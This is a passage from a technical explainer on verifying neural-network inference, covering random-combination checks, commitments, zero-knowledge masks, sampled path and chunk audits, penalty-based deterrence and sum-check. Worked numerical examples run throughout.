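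Lim and Yong address this by taking the challenge from an outside source. An auditor sends a random number after recording the prover's commitments, or both sides use a public beacon, which publishes random numbers on a schedule. The auditor must accept only one set of commitments per request. A prover that can register many sets and pick one later, or choose which beacon value applies, can again retry until it gets a favourable challenge. The prover can also refuse to answer an unfavourable challenge, so the auditor needs a rule for refusals.

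### Accepted claims can still be false

The verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most $2^{-K}$. The probability that an accepted claim is false also depends on how often the prover lies.

Suppose $K = 10$ and 1,024 out of every 1,025 claims are false. On average, one false claim passes along with the one true claim, so half of the accepted claims are false even though the check works as designed. With $K = 40$, only about one accepted claim in a billion would be false. If the prover never makes a true claim, every accepted claim is false, whatever $K$ is.

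The verifier usually doesn't know how often the prover lies, but it can see how often it accepts. Gozon and Tian give a bound that uses this. Every accepted claim is either true or a false one that slipped through, so for a soundness error of $\delta$,

$$\Pr[\text{accept}] \le \Pr[\text{true}] + \delta$$

A verifier that uses $K = 10$ and accepts 99% of claims can conclude that, on average, at least 98.9% of the claims are true. Similarly, since false claims that pass make up at most a share $\delta$ of all claims,

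$$\Pr[\text{false} \mid \text{accept}] \le \frac{\delta}{\Pr[\text{accept}]}$$

This gives about 0.1% for the verifier that accepts 99% of claims, and about 50% for the one facing the habitual liar, who gets only 2 of every 1,025 claims accepted.

### Hiding the activations with random masks

The verifier needs to see $x$ and $z$ to run Freivalds' check. But if $W$ is public, the prover can show that $z = Wx$ without revealing $x$ or $z$.

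This requires an additively homomorphic commitment, which lets anyone combine commitments to two numbers into a commitment to their sum without opening them. Pedersen's 1991 commitment scheme has this property, but a Merkle tree doesn't. The scheme uses two public elements $g$ and $h$ of a suitable group and commits to a number $a$ as $g^a h^t$, where $t$ is random. Multiplying $g^a h^t$ by $g^b h^{u}$ gives $g^{a+b} h^{t+u}$, a commitment to $a + b$.

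Suppose the prover has committed to $x = (1, 2)$ and $z = (5, 1)$, and treat the input as hidden. One round of the protocol, modulo 101, has three steps:

1. The prover picks a random mask $r = (40, 77)$, computes $s = Wr = (93, 43)$ and sends commitments to both.
2. The verifier flips a coin.
3. On heads, the prover opens $r$ and $s$, and the verifier checks that $s = Wr$. On tails, the prover opens only the sums $x + r = (41, 79)$ and $z + s = (98, 44)$. The verifier compares them with the combined commitments and checks that $z + s = W(x + r)$.

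If the coin lands tails, the first entry of $W(x + r)$ is 41 + 2·79 = 199, which is 98 modulo 101, and the second is 3·41 − 79 = 44, so the check passes.

A prover with a false $z$ can pass at most one of the two checks. If both held, then $s = Wr$ and $z + s = Wx + Wr$, and subtracting gives $z = Wx$. Suppose the prover has committed to the false activations (5, 2). If it computes $s$ honestly, it fails the tails check because $z + s$ is (98, 45) instead of (98, 44). If it commits to $s = (93, 42)$ to correct the sum, it fails the heads check because $Wr$ is (93, 43). It has to guess the coin in advance, so $K$ rounds with new masks have a soundness error of $2^{-K}$. Unlike the guarantee from Freivalds' check, this one depends on the prover being unable to break the commitments.

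Neither answer on its own reveals anything about $x$ or $z$. On heads, the verifier sees a random vector and its product with the public weights. On tails, it sees (41, 79), but every possible input has exactly one mask that produces this sum. The prover picks each of the 101² = 10,201 masks with equal probability, so $x + r$ is uniformly random whatever $x$ is, and $z + s$ is $W$ times that random vector. The random numbers inside the commitments add up in the same way and reveal nothing either. A simulator that guesses the coin can produce the same records without knowing $x$, which makes the protocol zero-knowledge.

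The two answers together reveal everything, since (41, 79) − (40, 77) = (1, 2). The prover must use a new mask in every round, because the coin might come up heads in one round and tails in another.

A larger challenge replaces many rounds here too. Instead of flipping a coin, the verifier picks a number $c$ from 0 to 100, and the prover opens $cx + r$ and $cz + s$. The check passes only if

$$c\,(z - Wx) + (s - Wr) = 0$$

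If $z$ is false, at most one value of $c$ satisfies this equation, so a single round has a soundness error of 1/101. For $c = 10$, the honest prover opens (50, 97) and (42, 53), and $W$ times the first vector equals the second. Replacing 101 with a prime near $2^K$ makes the soundness error about $2^{-K}$ in one round.

### ReLU and simulated players

The masks work because $W(x + r) = Wx + Wr$, but $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + r)$ doesn't generally equal $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(r)$. In this example, the numbers from 51 to 100 represent −50 to −1. The first hidden sum is 5 and its mask is 93, or −8, so the masked sum is 98, or −3, which ReLU turns into 0. Applying ReLU separately gives 5 for the real value and 0 for the mask, which add up to 5. The verifier can't correct for the difference without knowing the sign of the hidden value, which the mask conceals.

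*ZKBoo* (Giacomelli, Madsen and Orlandi, 2016) describes a proof that handles such steps by having the prover simulate a computation among three players. It works on Boolean circuits, in which every value is a bit. The prover splits each secret bit into three random bits, called shares, that add up to the secret modulo 2. Any two shares are just random bits, so recovering the secret takes all three. Each player holds one share of every value.

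To add two secrets, each player adds its own shares. Multiplication is harder, because a product of sums mixes everyone's shares. To multiply $a$ and $b$, player $i$ computes

$$w_i = a_i b_i + a_{i+1} b_i + a_i b_{i+1} + R_i - R_{i+1}$$

where player 1 follows player 3, and $R_1, R_2, R_3$ are random bits. Adding $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ gives all nine products of a share of $a$ and a share of $b$, which make up $ab$, while the random bits cancel.

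ReLU is easy to express this way. If a number is written as a sign bit (1 if it is negative) followed by other bits, ReLU multiplies each of the other bits by one minus the sign bit. For example, the lowest bit of 5 is 1, and the multiplier is also 1 because 5 is positive. The prover might split the lowest bit into (1, 1, 1) and the multiplier into (0, 1, 0), and draw the random bits (1, 0, 1). The players then get 0, 1 and 0, which add up to 1, so ReLU keeps the bit.

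The prover writes out everything each of the three players would compute and commits to the three records. It also reveals each player's share of the output, and these shares must add up to the claimed output. The verifier picks one player at random. The prover then opens that player's record and the next player's, which lets the verifier recompute every step the chosen player took. The third player's record stays closed, which keeps the secrets hidden.

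If the output is false, at least one player's record must contain a wrong step, and the verifier picks that player with probability at least 1/3. The soundness error is therefore 2/3 per round and $(2/3)^K$ after $K$ rounds. Reaching $2^{-40}$ takes 69 rounds, compared with 40 when the error is 1/2 per round.

Giacomelli and colleagues tested their method on the hash functions SHA-1 and SHA-256, which are tiny compared with a language model. The records grow with the number of multiplications, and the prover must produce new ones for every round. In a Boolean circuit, even addition needs multiplications to handle carries, so the linear layers are no longer as simple as they were modulo 101. Proofs of large networks therefore tend to use other tools, such as sum-check, for the linear layers.

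### Slalom

A trusted machine can also do the ReLU steps itself. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) combines this idea with Freivalds' check and masking. Its verifier is an enclave, a part of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Enclaves are slow, so the verifier sends the matrix multiplications to an untrusted graphics processor next to it and checks the results. It computes ReLU and other nonlinear steps itself. These steps make up only about 1.5% of the work in VGG16, an image-recognition network.

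The enclave has to check single inputs with little computation, so it draws a secret vector $v$ and computes $v^\top W$ once, before any input arrives. In the example, it would store (7, 20) and (67, 95). Checking each new input then takes only two short sums of products. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that is 8,192 multiplications instead of 16.8 million.

Slalom uses two secret vectors per layer, with entries from a range of about a million numbers, so the soundness error is about $2^{-40}$ per layer. For a 50-layer network, Tramèr and Boneh add up the per-layer soundness errors and get a total of less than 1 in 22 billion.

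The enclave hides the customer's data from the graphics processor by sending $x + r$ instead of $x$. It receives $W(x + r)$ and subtracts $Wr$, which it has computed in advance, to get $Wx$. With the numbers from the masked check, it would send (41, 79), receive (98, 44), subtract (93, 43) and get (5, 1). It can then apply ReLU to the unmasked values and add a new mask to the result for the next layer. The masks hide the data from the processor, but the verifier still sees everything.

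Slalom processed 6 to 20 times as many inputs per second with checking alone as running the whole network inside the enclave did, and 4 to 11 times as many with both checking and masks. These figures exclude the time needed to prepare the masks. Each mask works only once, and computing $Wr$ for a new one takes as much arithmetic as the layer itself. Merbaum and colleagues point out that Slalom's reusable secret vectors leak over repeated queries. The customer also has to trust the enclave, and Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that researchers had already found attacks on the Intel enclaves that Slalom used.

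### Maverick

Merbaum and colleagues designed Maverick for a customer who wants to use a large open model on someone else's server and check every matrix multiplication on a laptop. Like Slalom, it has to check single inputs with little computation, but they also wanted new challenges to take little computation.

A challenge vector with only a few nonzero entries saves the client work, because the client has to combine only a few rows of $W$. But if $t$ of the $m$ entries are nonzero, the check misses a single wrong value with probability at least $1 - t/m$. Maverick fixes this with an error-correcting code, which turns a list of numbers into a longer one so that any error in the original affects many positions in the longer list.

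Suppose we replace the example's two activations $(z_1, z_2)$ with the four totals $z_1 + k z_2$ for $k = 0, 1, 2, 3$. The error (0, 1) then becomes (0, 1, 2, 3), which is nonzero in three of four places. Any error $(d_1, d_2)$ changes at least three of the totals, because $d_1 + k d_2$ is zero for at most one value of $k$ unless $d_1$ and $d_2$ are both zero. Checking one total at random therefore finds any error with probability at least 3/4. To check the total for $k = 3$, the verifier needs the first row of $W$ plus three times the second, (10, −1), which anyone can compute in advance. Multiplying it by the input (1, 2) gives 8. The correct activations also give 5 + 3·1 = 8, while the false ones give 5 + 3·2 = 11.

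Merbaum and colleagues prove that a challenge with $t$ nonzero entries misses an error with probability at most

$$(1 - \delta)^t + \frac{1}{p - 1}$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest share of positions that any error affects after encoding. The first term covers the case in which the challenge lands only on unaffected positions, and the second covers an accidental cancellation. Tests on single matrices used $\delta = 1/2$, $t = 31$ and a prime of about two billion. With these values, one challenge misses an error with a probability of about $2^{-30}$, and two together bring the probability well below the target of $2^{-40}$. For a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, checking a product took 4 milliseconds, and computing it took 135. The precomputation took about two and a half minutes, but it is needed only once per matrix, and everyone can share the result.

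When Maverick only verifies, the server runs the whole model and sends the client the result of every matrix multiplication. The client computes the steps in between, such as attention and activation functions, to get each multiplication's input, then checks the claimed result. For the tokens of a prompt, it applies Freivalds' trick across the batch, combining all the claims about one matrix with secret random coefficients so that it needs only one check per matrix. The client and server must get identical results for the steps in between, so Maverick builds these from five basic operations that all standard processors round in the same way. The model's weights and the inputs to each multiplication are whole numbers, which makes the check exact. Rounding them to whole numbers barely affected how well the models predicted text.

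A laptop without a graphics card generated about 8 verified tokens per second with Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and 7 to 15 with Llama 4, which has 400 billion. Checking a token from Qwen3-32B took only 8.5 milliseconds, but the server had to send 13.8 megabytes for it, which took about 120 milliseconds on a fast connection. Merbaum and colleagues report that the laptop and a desktop ran Qwen3-32B 81 to 270 times faster with Maverick than on their own. That comparison overstates Maverick's advantage, because the model didn't fit in either machine's memory and had to be read from disk repeatedly.

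In these tests, the client reused its secret challenges, which kept its storage down to 1.65 gigabytes. Replacing all of them takes about 1.5 seconds with a precomputed table of 256 gigabytes, or more than 7 seconds without it, because the client then has to read the entire model. The client would rarely need to replace its challenges if it did so only after catching the server cheating.

Maverick can also hide the prompt from the server with masks. It builds each mask from a few columns of a public matrix, so the client can remove the mask's effect by adding up a few precomputed columns instead of multiplying by $W$. The prompt's secrecy depends on a cryptographic assumption that such masks look random. With masks, every matrix multiplication needs its own exchange of messages, 257 per token for Qwen3-32B, which is practical only over very fast connections such as those inside a data centre.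 With or without masks, the client sees all the hidden activations, so Maverick suits models whose weights are already public.

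## What does checking a random sample of layers or neurons miss?

A sampled check covers only a few parts of the trace, so it takes less work and discloses less than a random-combination check, but it misses any error outside the sample. A random-combination check finds a wrong value anywhere in a layer because every value enters the total, which also means the verifier needs every value.

In the false trace (1, 2, 5, 2, 8), only the equation for the second hidden neuron fails, so a verifier who checks one of the three equations at random finds the error with probability 1/3.

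A verifier can also work backwards from the output. It first checks the output equation, which holds. It then checks one of the two hidden neurons that feed the output, chosen at random, against the input. The verifier finds the error this way with probability 1/2. If the prover had instead given the correct hidden activations and a false output, (1, 2, 5, 1, 8), a verifier working backwards would find the error every time, while one making a single random check would still find it only a third of the time.

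### The odds of hitting a bad part

Suppose the verifier could check $M$ parts of a trace, $b$ of them are bad, and it checks $s$ different parts chosen at random. There are $\binom{M}{s}$ possible samples, and $\binom{M-b}{s}$ of them avoid every bad part. The chance of missing the error is therefore

$$q = \binom{M-b}{s} \Big/ \binom{M}{s}$$

In the example, $M = 3$ and $b = 1$. One check misses the error with probability 2/3, and two different checks miss it with probability 1/3. Two random checks are therefore more likely to catch the error on this trace than checking the path, which also covers two neurons.

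If only one part is bad, the formula reduces to $1 - s/M$. Each extra sample then lowers the chance of a miss by $1/M$, whereas each extra round of random combinations halves it. If one of 161 parts is bad, a verifier who checks 160 of them still misses it with probability 1/161, or 0.6%. Eight coin-flip rounds of Freivalds' check miss an error in a layer less often than that.

Sampling works much better when the errors are widespread. The table gives the chance of detection for 161 parts.

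| Bad parts | 3 samples | 20 samples | 80 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 12.4% | 49.7% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 23.4% | 74.8% |
| 8 | 14.3% | 66.3% | 99.7% |
| 80 | 87.5% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

A prover can change one activation in a trace and fail only one check, which a random sample may miss. An error-correcting code like Maverick's spreads errors, which is why one wrong activation in the example changed three of the four encoded totals. A Merkle tree only commits the prover to the values, so there is still only one failed equation to find. Lim and Yong describe the same problem in their own system, which proves randomly chosen parts of a run. A stronger proof for each part doesn't help if the verifier never selects the part containing the error.

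### A path from the output to the input

Anchuri and colleagues decided against checking single random neurons. In their experiments, the activations of two different models usually diverged only in late layers, so a check in an early layer would probably pass even when the output was false. Their path test instead visits every layer and ends at the input, which the verifier knows and the prover can't change.

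Given an honest commitment to the weights, the test has four steps:

1. The prover runs the network, commits to the trace and sends the commitment with the claimed output.
2. The verifier sends a random string, which determines a path. The path starts at a random output neuron, moves to a random neuron among those that feed it, and continues in this way back to the input.
3. For each neuron on the path, the prover opens its activation, the activations that feed it and the weights on those connections.
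4. The verifier checks the openings against the two commitments and recomputes every neuron on the path. It accepts only if all of them match.

The verifier doesn't store the model or the trace, but it sees a fair amount of both, because a neuron in a fully connected layer takes input from the whole previous layer. To check a single path through Llama-2-7B, Anchuri and colleagues open one row of 4,096 numbers from each of the 192 tables in the trace. This reveals about 786,000 real activations, or one sixty-fourth of the trace.

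Repeating the test gradually gives away the model, because the prover also opens the weights unprotected. One path reveals the weights of only one neuron per layer, but a verifier who ran 4,096 random paths would see the weights of about 63% of the neurons in a 4,096-neuron layer. Anchuri and colleagues suggest that the prover could answer each challenge with a zero-knowledge proof about the path instead of opening it. They expect this to take less computation than proving the whole run, but they haven't built it.

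### Swapped models

The path test works best against a prover who runs a different model and submits the trace that model actually produced. Suppose the prover replaces the example's hidden weights with (1, 1) and (2, −1) and keeps the output weights. On the input (1, 2), this network has hidden activations 3 and 0 and an output of 6. The output equation holds, but the original weights give 5 and 1 for the hidden neurons, so the checks on both neurons fail. Every path includes one of these neurons, so checking any path exposes the fraud.

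Anchuri and colleagues generalise this with a property they call trace separation. Two models have it if, whenever their outputs on the same input differ by at least some distance $\delta_{\text{out}}$, their traces differ by at least $\delta_{\text{trace}}$, except with a small probability $\varepsilon_{\text{sep}}$. The verifier also needs a good test. Such a test always accepts the honest trace, and it accepts a trace at least $\delta_{\text{trace}}$ away with probability at most $\varepsilon_{\text{tst}}$. Their theorem says that, under these two conditions, a swapped model escapes detection with probability at most

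$$\varepsilon_{\text{sep}} + \varepsilon_{\text{tst}}$$

The proof is that a swapped model whose output is far from the correct one can pass only if the traces happen to be close or the test fails to detect that they are far apart.

The theorem depends on two conditions, and nobody has proved either for real networks. By definition, a good test must reject any distant trace, including a forged one. The path test can't guarantee that, because a forger can change one neuron and compute the rest honestly, producing a very different trace that fails only one check. But the theorem only requires the test to work on the real traces of substitute models, and Anchuri and colleagues looked for experimental evidence that it does.

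They first compared two copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights. They trained one to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels, then ran both on 3,522 pictures of dogs, with 50 random paths per picture. The models agreed closely in the first layers, which detect simple features, and differed more in later ones. The models were still distinguishable when both learned to tell dogs from cats using different dog pictures, and when they learned to distinguish dog breeds.

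The language-model experiment compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, a realistic substitute whose weights differ from the original's by about 5% on average. On 25 short texts, the average difference per block rose from about 0.013 at the start of the network to 0.267 in the last of its 32 blocks. Anchuri and colleagues didn't test a copy with less precise weights, which may produce activations much closer to the original's. They leave the effect of rounding in such models to future work.

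### Separation is not the same as a failed check

The differences in these experiments are "separation values". If $W$ stands for the real weights of a layer, $a$ for the real activations entering it and $\tilde a$ for the substitute's, the separation value is

$$\big|\,\phi(Wa) - \phi(W\tilde a)\,\big|$$

The separation value measures how far apart the two traces are, but the verifier compares the claimed output of a neuron with $\phi(W\tilde a)$, so the two can disagree. In the false trace (1, 2, 5, 2, 8), the inputs are correct, so the separation value at the second hidden neuron is 0, but that neuron's check fails. At the output neuron, the separation value is |9 − 8| = 1, but the check passes.

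Large separation values are therefore good evidence that two models have different traces, but only indirect evidence that the path test rejects the wrong one. Anchuri and colleagues say the test never failed when they compared models with very different behaviour. They describe how to estimate $\varepsilon_{\text{tst}}$ by running the test many times on each trace, but they don't report an estimate.

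The same problem affects their tests of forged traces. They assumed a prover who gets an output from another model, knows the real weights and tries to construct hidden activations that fit both the output and the weights. One attack used gradient descent, the step-by-step optimisation also used to train networks. On a tiny network that classifies irises, the forged activations matched the real ones to within 0.001 at the output layer in 78.6% of attempts, but never at all three layers at once. On Llama-2-7B, the forged activations differed from the real ones by an average of at least 0.373 along each of about 3.5 million paths.

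A second attack worked backwards through the iris network, approximately inverting one layer at a time. None of 120 attempts matched every layer to within 0.0001, but 73.3% did when the tolerance was 0.1. A verifier who sets a loose tolerance to allow for rounding may therefore accept forgeries. A third attack swapped the scores of the most and least likely next words in Llama-2-7B's output and then adjusted the hidden activations to fit. It came much closer to the real activations, with a minimum distance of 0.031.

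These attacks failed to reproduce the real model's activations, but a forger doesn't need to reproduce them. The real activations lead to the correct output, which the forger wants to avoid. A forged trace can be far from the real one and still succeed, as long as it satisfies most of the equations. The experiments show that some natural ways of imitating the real trace don't work, but they provide little evidence about a prover who tries to keep the number of failed equations small.

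### What one path can't catch

Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that if such a prover puts its error in a single neuron of a layer with $N$ neurons, one random path hits that neuron with a probability of only $1/N$. The example above has $N = 2$, so the probability is 1/2. With $N = 4{,}096$, it is about 0.02%, and a verifier would need about 2,800 independent paths for an even chance of finding the error.

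Language models are especially vulnerable because they have many output neurons, one for each possible next token. Suppose a model picks the token with the highest score. A prover who wants a different token can run the whole network honestly and then raise that token's score above all the others. Only that output neuron's equation fails, so a random path finds the error only if it starts there. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each path has a 1 in 32,000 chance of finding it. Always checking the chosen token's score doesn't fully solve the problem, because a prover who wants the second most likely token can lower the top token's score instead.

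Only full soundness, the guarantee against invented traces, would rule out such attacks. Anchuri and colleagues describe it as an open problem for language models. They consider it settled for classifiers with two possible answers, where a cheating prover can only flip the result. But flipping the result may take only one false hidden activation, and the $1/N$ limit applies to that too. Anchuri and colleagues are working on ways to sample the more sensitive neurons more often, and they suggest combining several paths, which would make proofs larger.

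### Sampling whole chunks

A verifier can also check every neuron in a few layers instead of one neuron in every layer. Lim and Yong do this in Sampled Layerwise Proofs, the system they tested against offline retries. The prover commits to the activations at every boundary between chunks of the network. Neighbouring chunks share one commitment, so the prover can't claim that a chunk received different activations from those the previous chunk produced. A random challenge then selects some chunks, and for each one the prover gives a cryptographic proof that the committed weights turn its committed input into its committed output.

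Lim and Yong divide Llama-2-70B's 80 blocks into 161 chunks. Another chunk at the start turns the text into numbers, and one at the end computes the scores for the next token, making 163 in total. The prover always has to prove the first and last chunks because they connect the trace to the prompt and the answer. In the largest test, the challenge selected three of the other 161, so the prover proved five chunks. If only one of those 161 chunks was bad, the chance of finding it was 3/161, or 1.9%.

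The two fixed chunks prevent the prover from changing the answer after committing to the trace, but it can still invent activations in the middle of the run and compute the last chunk honestly from there. If the prover invents the activations at one boundary and leaves the rest of the trace unchanged, the chunks on both sides of that boundary become false. To have only one false chunk, it must recompute everything after the invented boundary, as in the trace (1, 2, 5, 2, 8).

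The challenge that selects which chunks to check has to come from outside the prover. Otherwise, the prover can retry offline until the sample misses every false chunk. An outside challenge limits the prover to one attempt, but with 3 of 161 chunks sampled, a trace with one false chunk still escapes detection 98.1% of the time. A prover that could retry would need only 1.02 attempts on average.

A prover could skip most of a network's computation and still make only two chunks false by reusing the middle of the trace from an honest earlier run on a prompt of the same length. It would compute the first chunk from the new prompt, then substitute the old activations for the second chunk's output. It would also replace the second-to-last chunk's output with activations that lead to whatever answer it wants. The reused chunks between these two are all valid, so three random samples find a false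 chunk with probability 3.7%. An auditor who kept the commitments from earlier requests might notice the reuse, provided that identical activations always produce identical commitments.

The path test would easily catch this prover, because every path crosses the two joins, where almost all the activations in a layer are inconsistent with the layer before. But a path usually misses an error in a single neuron, which a chunk proof finds whenever the challenge selects that neuron's chunk. Lim and Yong warn that the profit from cheating depends on the attack, and that an estimate based only on the chance of hitting a bad chunk isn't enough.

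The auditor can ask for more chunks later, up to all 163, without new commitments, but only if the prover has kept the trace or can reproduce it. Lim and Yong proved every chunk of a run for the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, but not for the 70-billion-parameter model.

### Choosing where to look

A verifier with a limited budget might check the layers where an error would do the most damage. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) estimates each layer's influence from its weight matrix $W$, using the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, which describe how strongly the layer stretches different inputs. In the paper's experiments, layers with a few unusually large eigenvalues tended to affect the output most. An optimisation procedure then selects one or more runs of consecutive layers to maximise total influence within the budget.

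The prover commits to the activations in these and all other layers before it learns what the verifier will check. The commitment represents a table of activations as values of a polynomial in several variables, which lets the prover open one entry with a short proof. To audit an entry, the verifier asks the prover to open the activations that feed it, recomputes the entry from those activations and the weights, and compares the result with the committed value, allowing for rounding.

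Choosing layers by influence creates a weakness if the prover knows the rule, because it can put its errors in the layers that the verifier never checks. Baser and colleagues therefore mix the two approaches. With probability $\gamma$, the verifier checks the most influential layers, and otherwise it picks a random set that fits the budget. They tested this against a prover who knew the policy:

| Verifier's policy | Attacks that escaped | Attacks that escaped and changed the output |
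|---|---|---|
| always random ($\gamma = 0$) | 19.82% | 10.62% |
| random half the time ($\gamma = 0.5$) | 35.12% | 5.38% |
| always the most influential layers ($\gamma = 1$) | 100% | 3.98% |

A fixed selection is worse than it looks in the last column, because the prover knows in advance that it will escape. It can try attacks in private until it finds one that changes the output, and the verifier will then miss that attack every time. If the selection is at least partly random, every layer that fits in the verifier's budget has some chance of being audited.

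Baser and colleagues also give a bound that separates the choice of layer from the choice of entries within it. If the verifier selects a bad layer with probability $p$, a fraction $\rho$ of that layer's entries are wrong by more than the tolerance, and the verifier checks $k$ of them, it accepts with probability at most about

$$1 - p\,\big[1 - (1-\rho)^k\big]$$

Suppose the verifier picks the bad layer half the time and checks ten of its entries. If half of the layer's entries are wrong, the verifier finds an error almost 50% of the time. If one in 4,096 is wrong, it finds the error about 0.12% of the time. In their main comparison, Baser and colleagues report detecting 96% of attacks, which included random noise in the network and altered prompts. Such attacks tend to disturb many activations, so this figure is consistent with a low chance of finding a single targeted change.

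A verifier can also sample whole requests. Lim and Yong describe *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) as a system that selects some requests and audits them through verifiable computation, in which the prover supplies evidence that the computation was correct. If that evidence covers the entire request, the audit catches any error in a selected request, but requests outside the sample go unchecked. The same formula applies, with $M$ now the number of requests. A verifier can also select some requests and check only some chunks of each. The chance of catching an error is then the chance of selecting the request multiplied by the chance of checking the faulty chunk.

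### What the verifier sees

The path test and TensorCommitments both show the verifier real activations. Sampled Layerwise Proofs doesn't open any hidden activations, but Lim and Yong add no random masks to their proofs and warn that the proofs may leak information about the activations or weights. For a system that proves whole requests, privacy depends on whether the proofs are zero-knowledge.

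| Method | Sampled | Checked by | Real activations disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path test (Anchuri and colleagues) | one neuron in every layer | recomputing each neuron | yes, every activation that feeds a neuron on the path |
| Sampled Layerwise Proofs (Lim and Yong) | whole chunks, plus the first and last | a cryptographic proof per chunk | not opened, but the proofs may leak |
| TensorCommitments (Baser and colleagues) | selected layers, then entries within them | recomputing each entry | yes, the sampled entries and those that feed them |

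Baser and colleagues call their method privacy-preserving because the verifier never sees the whole set of activations. This is weaker than zero knowledge because each audit reveals some real activation values, and a verifier who runs many audits accumulates them.

Rival states may be unwilling to disclose even a few real activations or weights. In 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed recomputing the sampled evidence in a sealed facility, where the verifier would see only the verdict. The facility could compare the results exactly without cryptographic proofs, and the verifier wouldn't accumulate activations from one audit to the next.

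The sampling law still applies to the evidence that enters the facility. If the evidence covers only a few layers of a run, the check misses any error elsewhere in the run. But because nobody sees the evidence, disclosure is no longer a reason to keep the sample small, and the facility could recompute entire runs if it had enough computing power. Both sides do have to trust the facility, however. The prover needs assurance that only the verdict gets out, and the verifier needs assurance that the machines inside perform the comparison and that the evidence comes from the run in question.

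### When a low chance of detection is enough

A low chance of detection per run can still expose a prover who cheats often. If each audit of a false run detects it with probability $p$, then $k$ independent audits detect at least one with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

For $p = 3/161$, Lim and Yong calculate that 37 audits of false runs give a 50% chance of catching the prover, and 160 give a 95% chance. On average, the prover is caught at about the 54th such audit. A company that secretly serves a cheaper model to thousands of customers would therefore soon be caught.

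The audits must use separate random samples for this to work. Lim and Yong's method can pack several requests into one trace to save time, but those requests all share one sample. Twelve packed requests therefore count as one audit, and treating them as twelve overestimates the chance of catching the prover.

Penalties strengthen the effect. Suppose a prover gains $g$ from a false run, the verifier audits a fraction $a$ of runs, and a prover who gets caught pays $F$. Lim and Yong give a necessary condition for deterring a prover who cares only about average profit:

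$$a\,p\,F > g$$

For $p = 3/161$, the penalty must exceed 54 times the gain if the verifier audits every run, or 537 times if it audits one run in ten. Such penalties may be easy to arrange for ordinary requests. If a provider saves one cent by using a cheaper model, the penalty at the lower audit rate need only be $5.37. Anchuri and colleagues suggest that customers could also pay only for results that pass a check, which gives the provider a reason to be honest on every request.

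The argument works only if someone can collect the penalty. It fails if the prover can retry for a better challenge or refuse to answer without penalty. Honest provers must also almost never fail the check, or rounding errors would expose them to the same heavy fines.

A single high-stakes run is a much harder case. Suppose a prover stands to gain $10 million from one false output and falsifies only one chunk. Even if the verifier is certain to audit that run, the prover escapes detection with probability 98.1%, so the penalty has to exceed $537 million to deter it. A company might go bankrupt before paying that much, and a state that gains a military advantage may not care about exposure afterwards.

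A long record of honest runs doesn't help much either. If a provider has passed about 16,100 audits without a failure, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its runs were false in this way. But the provider could have behaved honestly until now to cheat on the next run. The formula for repeated audits counts only audits of false runs, and in that case there would be only one.

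The bound from Gozon and Tian also concerns the average claim. With a soundness error of 158/161, a verifier who accepts every claim can conclude only that at least 1.9% of them are true. To rely on one particular output, the verifier has to check every chunk of that run. It can do this for only the important runs, but it has to identify them while the prover still has the trace.

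## How does a zero-knowledge proof of a whole inference work?

A zero-knowledge proof covers every neuron in a run, so a verifier who must rely on one particular output doesn't have to settle for a sample. The prover usually builds it in five steps:

1. It writes the network as equations between whole numbers.
2. It commits to the weights once, and to the trace of each run.
3. It reduces the claim about the output, layer by layer, to a claim about the input.
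4. It proves steps such as ReLU and softmax by showing that their inputs and outputs appear together in a fixed table.
5. It opens the commitments at a few random points to settle the claims that remain.

These steps make false claims hard to prove, but hiding the weights and activations also requires random masks, which some systems leave out.

### Whole-number equations

The proof works in a finite field, so the prover first needs an integer model, a version of the network in which every step is exact whole-number arithmetic. The integer model usually loses some accuracy. Weighted sums carry over directly, but the prover must supply extra values for rounding.

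Suppose the integer model divides 37 by 8 and rounds the result to 5. The prover supplies the result $c$ and a remainder $u$, and the verifier needs to know that

$$37 + 4 = 8c + u, \qquad 0 \le u < 8$$

Adding half of 8 makes the division round to the nearest whole number. The correct values are $c = 5$ and $u = 1$. No other values work over the ordinary whole numbers, since $c = 4$ would need $u = 9$. But modulo 101, $c = 17$ and $u = 6$ also pass, because 8·17 + 6 = 142, which is 41 modulo 101. So the proof has to limit $c$ too. If $c$ is at most 11, the right side is at most 95 and can't wrap around.

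*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a prover for open language models with about 30 billion parameters, attaches limits like these to every equation of the model. It works modulo a prime of about two billion. A single weighted sum in such a model can reach 2²⁹, a quarter of that prime, which leaves little margin.

### One round of sum-check

The example network's output is a sum of two products, 9 = 2·5 + (−1)·1. Sum-check, a protocol that Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, reduces a claim about such a sum to a claim about a single product at a random point.

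Number the two hidden neurons 0 and 1. The line $2 - 3X$ passes through their output weights, 2 at $X = 0$ and −1 at $X = 1$. The line $5 - 4X$ passes through their activations in the same way. The product of the two lines is

$$g(X) = (2 - 3X)(5 - 4X) = 10 - 23X + 12X^2$$

and the claimed output is $g(0) + g(1)$. The round goes as follows, modulo 101:

1. The prover sends the coefficients of $g$, which are 10, −23 and 12.
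2. The verifier checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 10 - 1 = 9$.
3. The verifier picks a random number, say 7, and computes $g(7) = 437$, which is 33 modulo 101.
4. The verifier compares this with the product of the two lines at 7. They give −19 and −23, or 82 and 78 modulo 101, and their product is also 33.

A prover who claims an output of 10 can't send $g$, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 9. It might instead send $10 - 21X + 11X^2$, whose values there are 10 and 0. This differs from $g$ by $2X - X^2$, which is zero only at 0 and 2, so the prover escapes detection for exactly two of the 101 possible challenges. At 7, for example, its polynomial gives 99 instead of 33. Two different polynomials of degree at most 2 agree in at most two places, so the verifier accepts the false claim with probability at most 2/101, whatever polynomial the prover sends.

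A larger field makes this negligible. With the prime $2^{61} - 1$, the bound is about $2^{-60}$. Sable keeps its small prime for speed but draws these challenges from an extension field, where each element is made of four ordinary field elements, much as a complex number is made of two real ones. This field has about $2^{124}$ elements, so the bound for one such round is about $2^{-123}$.

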